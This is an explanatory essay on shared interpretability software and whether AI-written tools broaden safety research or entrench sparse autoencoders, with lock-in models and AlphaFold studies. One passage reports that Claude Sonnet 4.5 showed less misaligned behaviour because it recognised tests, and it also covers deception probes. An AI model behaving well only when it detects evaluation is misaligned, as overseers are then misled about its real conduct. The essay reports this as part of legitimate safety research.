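# Open interpretability tools as shared infrastructure for AI safety research

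## What the shared interpretability tools are and what is in dispute

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set automatically during training, so its developers can see what it answers much more easily than how it reached the answer. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that interpretability matters for safety because developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict or rule out behaviours such as deception. He argued that the same opacity makes it hard to find firm evidence that such risks exist on a large scale.

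Most interpretability researchers share a small set of open software libraries, pre-trained components and free online services, and AI systems now write part of that software. Researchers disagree about whether these shared tools help many lines of safety research at once or mostly strengthen one approach that already has a lot of software behind it. That approach uses sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal numbers into simpler parts.

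### Activations and what researchers do with them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so a vector x leaves the layer as x + f(x), where f is the layer's computation. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of simple units called neurons, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a score for every possible next token.

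An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given point while it processes an input. A hook is code attached to a point in the network that reads or changes the activation there. The package page of NNsight, a library for reading and changing activations, gives an example with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The code runs the model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the activation about halfway through the model as ten lists of 768 numbers, one list per token. The example also includes an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how it affects the output. The code overwrites the first layer's output with zeros, and every later layer computes from the altered values.

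Much safety work needs little more than this. One example is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. A monitoring team might collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, fit a line that separates the two groups, and use it to flag new answers that look deceptive. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that probes were "really simple, really boring" and that they worked.

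Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction v to its activations x with strength a, so that x becomes x + av. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda's team recounts a case from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour reappeared at roughly 8%. This only partly corrected for test recognition, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves outside tests, but it showed that the 0% was little evidence of good behaviour there.

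Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can save an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt and write it into a run on the same sentence about the Colosseum. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activation carried the information about the city.

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because many individual neurons, the obvious place to look for concepts, seemed to make no sense. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network that runs out of neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones, which is called superposition, and that researchers must separate these concepts before they can study anything. Nick Cammarata retells this explanation in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks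 Are Already Clean*, but he no longer accepts it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers call the directions features and try to give each one a label, such as "mentions of Paris". A transcoder is a similar sparse network, but it learns to imitate one computation in the model, whereas an SAE reconstructs one activation. With a dictionary, a researcher can also draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

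### Four kinds of shared tool

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes the field's usual method as a cycle of decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. Each shared tool covers part of this work, but the split between tools does not match these three steps.

Access tools are libraries that let a researcher read and change activations. TransformerLens and NNsight are the best known. These libraries don't depend on a theory of what activations mean, and the same hook can supply data for a probe, a patching experiment or an SAE. Other developers build on them for different purposes. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a library that runs on NNsight and offers both attribution, which scores how much each input word mattered, and methods for seeking concepts in activations.

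Dictionary tools are software for training, storing, labelling and scoring dictionaries. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and SAEBench scores them. Both depend on the theory that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, so a researcher who doubts that theory has little reason to use them.

Circuit tools compute and display the chains of components behind a behaviour. They need not favour SAEs, although the most prominent one, circuit-tracer, does. Anthropic released this library as open source in 2025, and its attribution graphs consist of dictionary features, so somebody must train a dictionary first. *CircuitKIT* (2026) builds on TransformerLens and instead scores the model's own components, down to single neurons. After finding a circuit, it passes the scores in a standard record to the stages that test the circuit and apply it, for example to prune the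 model.

Hosted services run the work on someone else's computers. Neuronpedia is a public site for browsing features and graphs. Its *Introduction* describes it as a database and a set of free tools that need no setup and no GPU, the costly processor on which large models run. The page lists eight kinds of tool besides the programming interface. Two of them, the SAE browser and circuit tracing, depend on dictionaries. Steering works with dictionary features or with a user's own vectors. The other five cover neurons, attention heads, a method that renders activations in plain English, a "Jacobian lens" that displays the concepts active at each token, and a monitor for drift away from a model's assistant persona. The list doesn't show how much each tool is used.

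The other large service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre in Illinois. It keeps large open models loaded so that many researchers can run experiments on them at the same time. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, tests it locally on a small model and sends the same code to NDIF. NDIF's *The Fabric* contrasts this with commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude, where outsiders see only inputs and outputs. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, documents the research problem that the service is meant to address. Because large models are expensive and awkward to run, most interpretability research uses models far less capable than the leading ones, even where the weights of better models are public. This hinders teams that use probes as much as teams that use SAEs.

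### From TransformerLens to the tools of 2026

Early researchers attached hooks by hand in PyTorch, the general-purpose library most people use to write neural networks. According to *nnterp* (2025), TransformerLens, by Nanda and Joseph Bloom, followed in 2022, then pyvene and NNsight in 2024. TransformerLens used its own rewritten version of each model it supported, whereas NNsight wrapped the original.

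Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, its founder, Johnny Lin (2025), recalls that the site was for a while a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half of these scored better than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and he turned the site into a service for researchers generally. He made the code open source in March 2025, with accompanying data that covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and concepts.

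Access tools and dictionary tools were split into separate libraries in 2024. TransformerLens had just gained a class for splicing SAEs into a model, but Bryce Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had removed it at the last minute, and he directed its users to Bloom's SAELens. This left TransformerLens as a library that any method could use and SAELens as one for a single family of methods. Their communities still overlapped. Bloom had recruited Meyer to maintain TransformerLens and had also set Neuronpedia's new direction, and by January 2026 Neuronpedia described itself and SAELens as the same organisation.

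On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source library for generating attribution graphs on popular open models, with a display hosted by Neuronpedia. A later version added NNsight as an engine, so the library was no longer limited to a fixed list of supported models. TransformerLens changed in a similar way in April 2026. Its new maintainer, Jonah Larson, reported in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the library now also wraps original models and covers 48 architectures, whereas version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

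Neuronpedia has since added new methods while continuing to add dictionaries, judging by the announcements in its *The Residual Stream*. In January 2026 it added Gemma Scope 2, a large set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. It added plain-English readings of activations in May, a browser for attention heads in June and the Jacobian lens in July. The May and June posts also announced more SAEs.

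### An unsettled choice of method

Nobody yet knows which of these methods will make AI systems safer. SAEs were the field's biggest bet and have not met early expectations, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of his 2025 interview with Nanda. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it judged that it had learned little in the first six months about whether they gave a readable account of any activation. The team had measured how accurately and how sparsely its SAEs reconstructed activations, but it could not tell from those measurements what an SAE was good for. It now advises "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes or the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only after these have failed.

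In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle them. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports figures from his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that close to 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

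Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, since a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role in combination with others. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. It is not independent confirmation, because Cammarata is one of its five authors and all five are at Goodfire. If the claim holds, though, much of the existing dictionary software solves a problem that researchers could have avoided.

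This uncertainty now matters in practice because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write much of the software. Larson is building a tool in which Claude drafts the code that connects TransformerLens to a new model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a fast access library with 34 standard hook points. Lin built it with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance" and expects people to use it through their own agents. A maintainer, funder or laboratory has to choose what such agents work on. A human team that chooses the wrong method loses about a year, as the DeepMind team did. Large numbers of agents can build much more software around a wrong method before anyone corrects the choice, but they can also write software for neglected methods that nobody had time to support.

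### Two hypotheses about AI labour

AI labour here means research and engineering work by AI agents, with or without human direction. A research programme is a line of safety work with its own aims and methods, such as auditing models before release, monitoring them with probes, or reverse-engineering them completely. Two claims about how AI labour affects research programmes are in dispute.

The broad-benefit hypothesis is that more AI labour on the shared tools helps many research programmes. The entrenchment hypothesis is that this extra labour mainly draws effort to the approach the tools already favour, regardless of its merit. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations on three points.

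| | Broad-benefit hypothesis | Entrenchment hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Range of methods in use | Holds steady or widens, as methods that lacked software acquire it | Narrows towards dictionaries, as other methods fall further behind in software |
| Speed at which researchers drop weak methods | Rises, because a fair test against a simple baseline costs less | Falls, because each new variant and score makes the method look productive |
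| Where AI agents spend their effort | Across many programmes, following the problems researchers bring | On SAEs and their benchmarks, where code, examples and ready-made dictionaries are plentiful, even when a simpler method would do |

The words "whatever that approach's merit" affect what evidence is needed. If researchers turned to SAEs because SAEs consistently outperformed other methods in fair comparisons, the range of methods would narrow without anything having gone wrong. Counts of papers or downloads therefore cannot establish entrenchment without some measure of how well the methods work.

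Factors other than software can also keep a method in use. The DeepMind team blamed its slow progress on its choice of measurements. A commenter on its post, who had left interpretability out of the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, complained that mechanistic interpretability as a whole had been dominant for years and blamed the community's deference to admired individuals. Both explanations concern a period before agents did much of the work, and both could be true even if the tools played no part.

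Both hypotheses could be wrong. If the field mainly lacks good research questions or human attention, a large amount of competent code will change little in either direction.

Both views can be right about different kinds of tool. An agent that connects TransformerLens to a new model helps anyone who wants to train a probe, patch an activation or look at neurons in that model, while an agent that adds another SAE variant to SAELens helps people who already use SAEs. The two kinds are not fully separate, because dictionary and circuit tools run on access tools. When circuit-tracer adopted NNsight as an engine, for example, work on a neutral library made attribution graphs more widely usable. Work on access tools can therefore be useful to every research programme and still be most useful to the one with the most software that depends on them.

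## When shared tools widen or narrow research: theory and studies of other sciences

The argument for expecting AI labour on shared tools to help many research programmes has four premises:

1. Many programmes need the same operations on activations.
2. The cost of those operations limits what the programmes can do.
3. AI labour lowers that cost.
4. The lower cost does not distort researchers' choice of method.

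If all four premises hold, the broad-benefit hypothesis follows. A defender of the entrenchment hypothesis can accept that agents make common operations easier for everyone but deny that researchers will keep choosing methods on their merits. Most of the theory and the evidence from other sciences bears on that disagreement, but the premises about need and effort are not obviously true either.

### Common operations and what they cost

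The claim that many programmes need the same operations is the easiest to defend. Probes, patching experiments and SAEs all start from activations at a chosen layer. But copying out these activations may be a small part of the work. A monitoring team that wants to detect deceptive answers also needs many reliably labelled examples of deception, which an access library doesn't provide. If collecting those examples takes three months and copying out the activations takes a day, a perfect access library shortens the project by about 1%.

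That calculation applies only if the library already supports the model. If it doesn't, the researcher must either do lengthy engineering work or use a smaller model instead, and the field relies on weak models, which suggests that many choose the smaller model. So the premise seems sound for access tools but not for dictionary tools.

It is less clear that cost holds research back. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's richest technology companies, and easier-to-use hooks would not have solved the problem of what to measure when its work on SAEs stalled. But a rich laboratory's experience is weak evidence about small academic groups. Some evidence on such groups comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) reported that AlphaFold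 benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of publications in top journals. This is consistent with cost having held those researchers back. However, AlphaFold spares them an expensive laboratory experiment, while an access library saves much less.

AI agents write code quickly, but they save labour only if a maintainer can check the code in less time than it would take to write it. Checking can be slow because some mistakes raise no error. A hook attached one step too early, for example, returns a list of the right length, but every result that depends on it is wrong. For access tools, an agent can do the checking by running the same input through the original model and the wrapped one and comparing the numbers at every layer. No comparable test shows whether a dictionary contains the right features, so human checking is harder to replace there. Agents also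 do not lower the price of processors, and they may raise demand for them by starting more experiments.

Agents can copy from a great deal of SAE code and very little code for neglected methods, but this difference alone does not undermine the premise about undistorted choice. If agents cut the time for every method by the same proportion, they would favour the neglected methods. Suppose an experiment takes 2 weeks with a well-supported method and 20 weeks with one that has no software. If agents halve both times, the gap falls from 18 weeks to 9, so a researcher who prefers the unsupported method spends less extra time by choosing it. Choice could still be distorted if agents save proportionally more time where software already exists, or if a small early lead grows by itself, which economists have studied since the 1980s.

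### A model in which small leads become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied how people choose between technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. In the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. As soon as one side happens to get well ahead, everyone else joins it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small inducement would not make drivers switch. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient.

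Interpretability methods plausibly have increasing returns too. People who use a method report faults, write tutorials and publish code, which makes the method easier for the next person to use.

Applied to research, Arthur's basic model has two methods, A and B, and two equally common types of researcher. The researchers arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks the method that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. In the payoffs that Puffert, in *Path dependence*, adapts from Arthur, a person values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each technology gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. The arithmetic is shorter if every single adopter adds 1. With *a* earlier adopters of A and *b* earlier adopters of B, the values are then:

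| | Value of method A | Value of method B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who prefers A | 10 + *a* | 8 + *b* |
| Researcher who prefers B | 8 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

Suppose five people have adopted A and two have adopted B. A researcher who prefers B values A at 8 + 5 = 13 and B at 10 + 2 = 12, and picks A. Once A's lead, *a* − *b*, exceeds 2, both types of researcher pick A, so B gets no more adopters. The same holds in reverse if B leads by more than 2.

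Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. Lock-in occurs when the count first reaches 3 in either direction. Such a count takes an average of *k*² steps to get *k* away from zero, so lock-in takes an average of 3² = 9 adopters. Each adopter has chosen sensibly, but the winning method depends only on the order in which they happened to arrive.

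Neither outcome is worse overall in that model, because each type likes a different method. Arthur also described a case in which the inferior technology wins. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but A gains 1 for every ten adopters while B gains 3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second person, and so nobody ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 with the same number.

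With shared tools, work done for one method can also help its rival, an effect that Arthur left out. For example, a researcher who trains SAEs may fix a fault in an access library that other researchers use for probes. As an illustration that is not one of Arthur's results, suppose each adopter adds 1 to the value of the chosen method and 0.75 to the value of the other. A researcher who prefers B now values A at 8 + *a* + 0.75*b* and B at 10 + *b* + 0.75*a*, and picks A only if 0.25(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2. A's lead must therefore reach 9 adopters, instead of 3, before everyone picks A, and the expected time to lock-in rises from 9 adopters to 81.

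Other values show how quickly the effect grows. If each adopter adds *s* to the rival method, the lead must exceed 2/(1 − *s*).

| Amount each adopter adds to the rival method | Lead needed for lock-in | Expected adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | more than 4 | 25 |
| 0.75 | more than 8 | 81 |
| 0.9 | more than 20 | 441 |
| 1 | no lead is large enough | lock-in never happens |

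In this illustration, work that helps every method equally can never lock anyone in. Work that helps some methods more than others only delays lock-in, and the delay is measured in adopters, not months. If agents let researchers start projects ten times as fast, 81 adopters arrive in less time than nine used to.

The extension also assumes that adopters of each method help the other method equally, which is doubtful when dictionary tools run on access tools. Suppose that each adopter of B, a simple method built on hooks, still adds 0.75 to A, a dictionary method, while adopters of A add nothing to B. Method A then wins about 997 times in 1,000, even though both types of researcher are equally common. The numbers are invented, but a shared tool clearly can entrench one method if that method's users get most of the benefit.

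Puffert recounts an objection from Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that people can see bad outcomes coming and act together to avoid them. In the case where B would have been worth 31, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss later. Similarly, a research funder can pay for software before a promising method has users. Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor when a technique is new, so people may settle on one before they know what the alternatives would have been worth. Arthur found that rational guesses about what later adopters will choose can even strengthen lock-in. For example, a doctoral student who expects everyone to use SAEs has a reason to learn them first.

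It is hard to tell afterwards whether lock-in did any harm. Paul David, who developed the theory alongside Arthur, argued that the QWERTY keyboard won because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first, and that it kept out the Dvorak layout, which he considered superior. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that give it an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. It is similarly hard to tell whether the long popularity of SAEs did any harm.

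Researchers also have more freedom than the people in Arthur's model, who choose once and keep what they chose. A researcher can drop a method after one project or use a probe and an SAE on the same activations. The turn away from SAEs in 2025 suggests that a lead in software did not keep the people who had built it from switching. That lead also weakens whenever researchers move to a newer model, because each ready-made dictionary fits only the model whose activations it was trained on.

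### The hardware lottery

Arthur's model shows that lock-in is possible, but not that it happens in research. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued from history that it does. She uses the title term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that trains such networks, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with networks for images, but most of the field took no interest until the 2000s. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications done in parallel, while ordinary processors execute complicated instructions one after another. Graphics processors, which engineers had designed for video games and animation, solved this problem. In 2012 Google researchers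 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, and their researchers mostly used lower-level languages such as C++. Good libraries for neural networks began to appear only around 2002. Hooker concludes that the long popularity of rule-based AI is hard to separate from its fit with the programming tools of the time. Interpretability researchers are in a comparable position when one method has a library, a benchmark and a website, and another has only its inventor's script.

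Hooker's historical cases are suggestive, but she concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her cases are also mostly ideas that later succeeded. A wrong idea that lacked tools would have been neglected in a similar way, and historians have little reason to write about it.

Other researchers accept that the hardware lottery exists but dispute how harmful it is. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls its effect double-edged, because concentrating on what current machines can do also speeds up progress, as it did when neural networks advanced rapidly on graphics processors. Similarly, if SAE dictionaries are a good idea, the quickest way to find out may be for most researchers to spend a few years improving the same tools.

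Researchers can also change the tools. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, so that manufacturers have a market to build for. This should be much easier in interpretability. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. One person can write a library for reading activations, and agents reduce the work further. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* also repeats a warning from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that the prevailing way of doing research shapes which new tools people build. In interpretability, researchers who think in terms of features will tend to ask their agents for better dictionaries.

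Graphics processors are a useful comparison for access tools because engineers built them for a purpose unrelated to AI, and they revived a method that almost everyone had neglected. They also favor some methods over others. Hooker describes how capsule networks, a proposed improvement on standard image networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. An access library could have a similar bias. If its hook points suit dictionaries but leave out individual neurons, it unintentionally puts researchers who study neurons at a disadvantage.

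### Narrower topics among papers that use AI

The history of computing predates AI systems that do research. Two large studies have measured what happened in other sciences when researchers adopted AI, and their findings differ.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model scored 0.875 against the judgement of human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, 0.75% of the total.

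Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers per year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and first led a research project 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had another language model turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field, found each group's average position, and measured the distance from there to the group's farthest paper. After repeating this 1,000 times per field, they found that the AI papers covered a range 4.63% smaller than the other papers did. Because the groups were the same size, the gap isn't due to there being fewer AI papers. The AI papers also covered a smaller range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

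They measured engagement by how often papers that cite the same original work also cite one another. Ten such papers could have up to 45 citations among themselves, and the measure is the share of these that exist. This share was 22% lower for papers that followed AI work. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work in the area of a popular paper but take little notice of one another.

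This study is observational, and scientists who use AI differ from other scientists in other ways too. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

The finding about topics has further weaknesses. It compares two groups of papers rather than following a field before and after AI arrived. Because AI papers were under 1% of the total, they could cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. Abstracts that all mention neural networks also share vocabulary, which could make AI papers look more alike even if their scientific questions were as varied as those of other papers. Using the distance to the single farthest paper makes the result sensitive to outliers,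 although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over the topics, also showed more concentration among AI papers.

The study provides little direct evidence about interpretability. Interpretability belongs to computer science, which Hao and colleagues excluded along with mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves. In addition, most of the AI in their data is older statistical software that finds patterns in measurements, rather than agents that write code.

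Their explanation may carry over to interpretability. They tested several possible reasons why scientists use AI on some topics and not others. A topic's popularity, influence and funding made almost no difference, but the amount of available data did. In interpretability, the data-rich areas are the few open models for which somebody has already trained and labelled large dictionaries. An agent can start work on these models at once, which is what one would expect under the entrenchment hypothesis.

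### Wider research after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, studied AlphaFold, a single AI tool with a clear release date. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released free AlphaFold predictions for 365,000 proteins, and within a year it had released more than 200 million.

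The predictions added little for proteins whose structures were already known from experiments, but a great deal for the rest, so Hill and Stein used the proteins with known structures as a comparison group. They counted papers published from 2017 to 2024 on 546,646 well-documented proteins, excluding papers that only reported a structure, and compared growth in the two groups. For example, if papers on proteins with known structures had grown by 10% and papers on the others by 32%, the ratio would be 1.32/1.10 = 1.2, a relative increase of 20%.

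Basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on other proteins over the whole period after the release, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the increase had reached 35% to 40%. They compare the effect to a floodlight because researchers could see parts of the field that they couldn't see before.

Proteins with known structures had already received 9 to 18 times as many papers each as those without, because biologists had studied the most important proteins first. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers, and before 2021 the two groups had grown at similar rates. The results also held when they included proteins connected with Covid-19. When they counted a protein as having a known structure if a loosely similar one did, the increase shrank to between 7% and 17%.

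Something else that happened around 2021 could still explain part of the rise. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at which papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024, papers on proteins without a known structure cited it about 50% more often than the others did. This supports their explanation, but only about 2% of the papers cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold caused a shift of 16% to 25%, most of the researchers it influenced must have left it out of their references. Hill and Stein do think scientists cite it less than they should.

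Early drug development did not change in the same way. Hill and Stein counted published laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins, and found no shift towards proteins that had lacked a known structure. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many such tests unpublished. A likely explanation is that before a company tests drugs against a protein, somebody has to show what the protein does and how it contributes to a disease, which still takes long experiments on cells and animals.

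This result matters for the premise that cost limits research, because AlphaFold made one expensive step almost free and research expanded only as far as the next expensive step. An interpretability programme that next ran short of labelled examples of deception would be held back in the same way as the drug developers.

AlphaFold is also an imperfect analogy for AI labour on software. It supplied finished results that, judging by its confidence scores, were about equally reliable for both groups of proteins. AI agents may not be equally good at writing software for popular and neglected methods.

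Another difference is that both studies measured which subjects scientists work on, while the entrenchment hypothesis is about which methods they use. The range of subjects can widen while the range of methods narrows, or the reverse. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5% of the new protein structures deposited in 2024, three years after its release. Biologists were studying a wider range of proteins while more and more of them relied on the same tool. Interpretability researchers could likewise use SAEs on ever more models and behaviours, and a count of topics would show the field broadening even though they relied on the same method.

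### Where a tool helps most

Sun, Choi and Yin describe a case in which AI may have widened research. In a preprint, they tracked 245,396 experimentally determined protein structures. Before AlphaFold, the share that concerned new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After its release the fall stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been on the old trend. The change appeared among papers that cited AlphaFold and for proteins where its predictions were reliable. Sun, Choi and Yin caution that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, and that other AI tools for proteins appeared at about the same time.

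In Sun and colleagues' model, a researcher chooses the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the probability of success times the value of succeeding, minus the cost. For each project, Sun and colleagues divide the probability of success with the tool by the probability without it. They call the tool "data-reinforcing" if this ratio is highest for familiar, well-documented problems, since it then draws researchers towards those problems. They call it "frontier-expanding" if the ratio is highest where little is known.

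Hill and Stein place AlphaFold in the frontier-expanding group. Their example of a data-reinforcing tool is molecular replacement, an older technique that works out a protein's structure by starting from a similar known one, so it helps most where biologists have already solved many similar proteins. They found that AlphaFold made molecular replacement useful for unfamiliar proteins too, because its predictions could serve as the starting point. Before 2021, researchers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a similar known structure than for those without one. Once they could start from AlphaFold's predictions, the gap fell below 10 points.

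The same reasoning applies to a researcher choosing between an SAE project and a project with a neglected method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SAE project has a 50% chance of success and is worth 2 if it succeeds, while the other has a 10% chance and is worth 10. Both have an expected value of 1, so if they require the same resources, the researcher has no reason to prefer either. If agents then raise the chance of success to 80% for the SAE project and 30% for the other, the expected values become 1.6 and 3. The researcher now chooses the neglected method, even though the SAE project is still much more likely to succeed.

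If agents raise the neglected method's chance of success only from 10% to 12%, its expected value is 1.2 and the researcher chooses SAEs. This could easily happen with agents that stay close to whatever first worked, since existing code and examples will usually lead them to SAEs. It is less likely when an agent connects an access library to a model that nobody could previously study, because every method that uses hooks had almost no chance of success on that model before.

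## Libraries for reading and changing activations

Adding support for a new model to an access library helps every method only if researchers can use that library for every method's experiments. The main libraries all rely on PyTorch hooks, but they differ in how they name the parts of a model, whether they run the original model or a rewritten copy, and where they let researchers read or change activations. As a result, an experiment that takes three lines in one library can be impossible in another.

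### One experiment in PyTorch and in NNsight

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate NNsight on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The prompt is "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, for example from "truth" to "lie".

To write this in plain PyTorch, the researcher first has to find the neurons in the model's code. The MLP in each Llama layer computes a value for every neuron and then multiplies these values by a matrix called `down_proj`, which turns them back into a vector for the residual stream. The neurons' values are therefore the input to `down_proj`, and the hook has to run just before it:

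```python
def set_neurons(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
output = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The first two lines define a function that makes the change. The square brackets select every prompt in the batch, the last token of each prompt, and neurons 394, 5490 and 8929. The remaining lines attach the function to `down_proj` in layer 16, run the model and detach the function. If the researcher forgets the last line, the three neurons stay at 10 in every later run, with no error message.

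The effect inside the model is easy to work out. If neuron *j* has the value *h*ⱼ and its column in `down_proj` is the vector *d*ⱼ, the MLP adds the sum of all the products *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ to the residual stream. Setting three neurons to 10 changes that sum by

(10 − *h*₃₉₄)*d*₃₉₄ + (10 − *h*₅₄₉₀)*d*₅₄₉₀ + (10 − *h*₈₉₂₉)*d*₈₉₂₉.

The experiment is thus a form of steering, with a vector built from the directions of three neurons. Researchers who study neurons and researchers who study steering vectors have different theories of the model, but they need nearly the same access to it.

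In NNsight the same experiment looks like this:

```python
target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    target.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    output = model.output.save()
```

The researcher writes the change as if the neurons' values were already available. NNsight attaches the hooks it needs, runs the model and then removes the hooks, so the researcher doesn't have to remember to remove them. NNsight discards intermediate values to free memory, so the researcher calls `save` to keep the output.

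### The intervention graph and shared models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight to record the code inside a `with` block as an intervention graph before executing it. The graph describes the experiment, and a researcher can store it in a file or send it to another computer. This is a stronger reason for a new library than saving a few lines of code.

The graph extends an ordinary description of the model, which has a set of values *V* (such as a layer's output) and a set of operations *A* (such as multiplication by `down_proj`). The experiment adds its own values *V*′ and operations *A*′. Two kinds of link join the experiment to the model:

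- A getter runs from a value in *V* to an operation in *A*′, so the experiment can read from the model.
- A setter runs from a value in *V*′ to an operation in *A*, so the model continues with a number that the experiment supplied.

In the Llama example, a getter reads the neurons' values, an added operation overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the altered list to `down_proj`.

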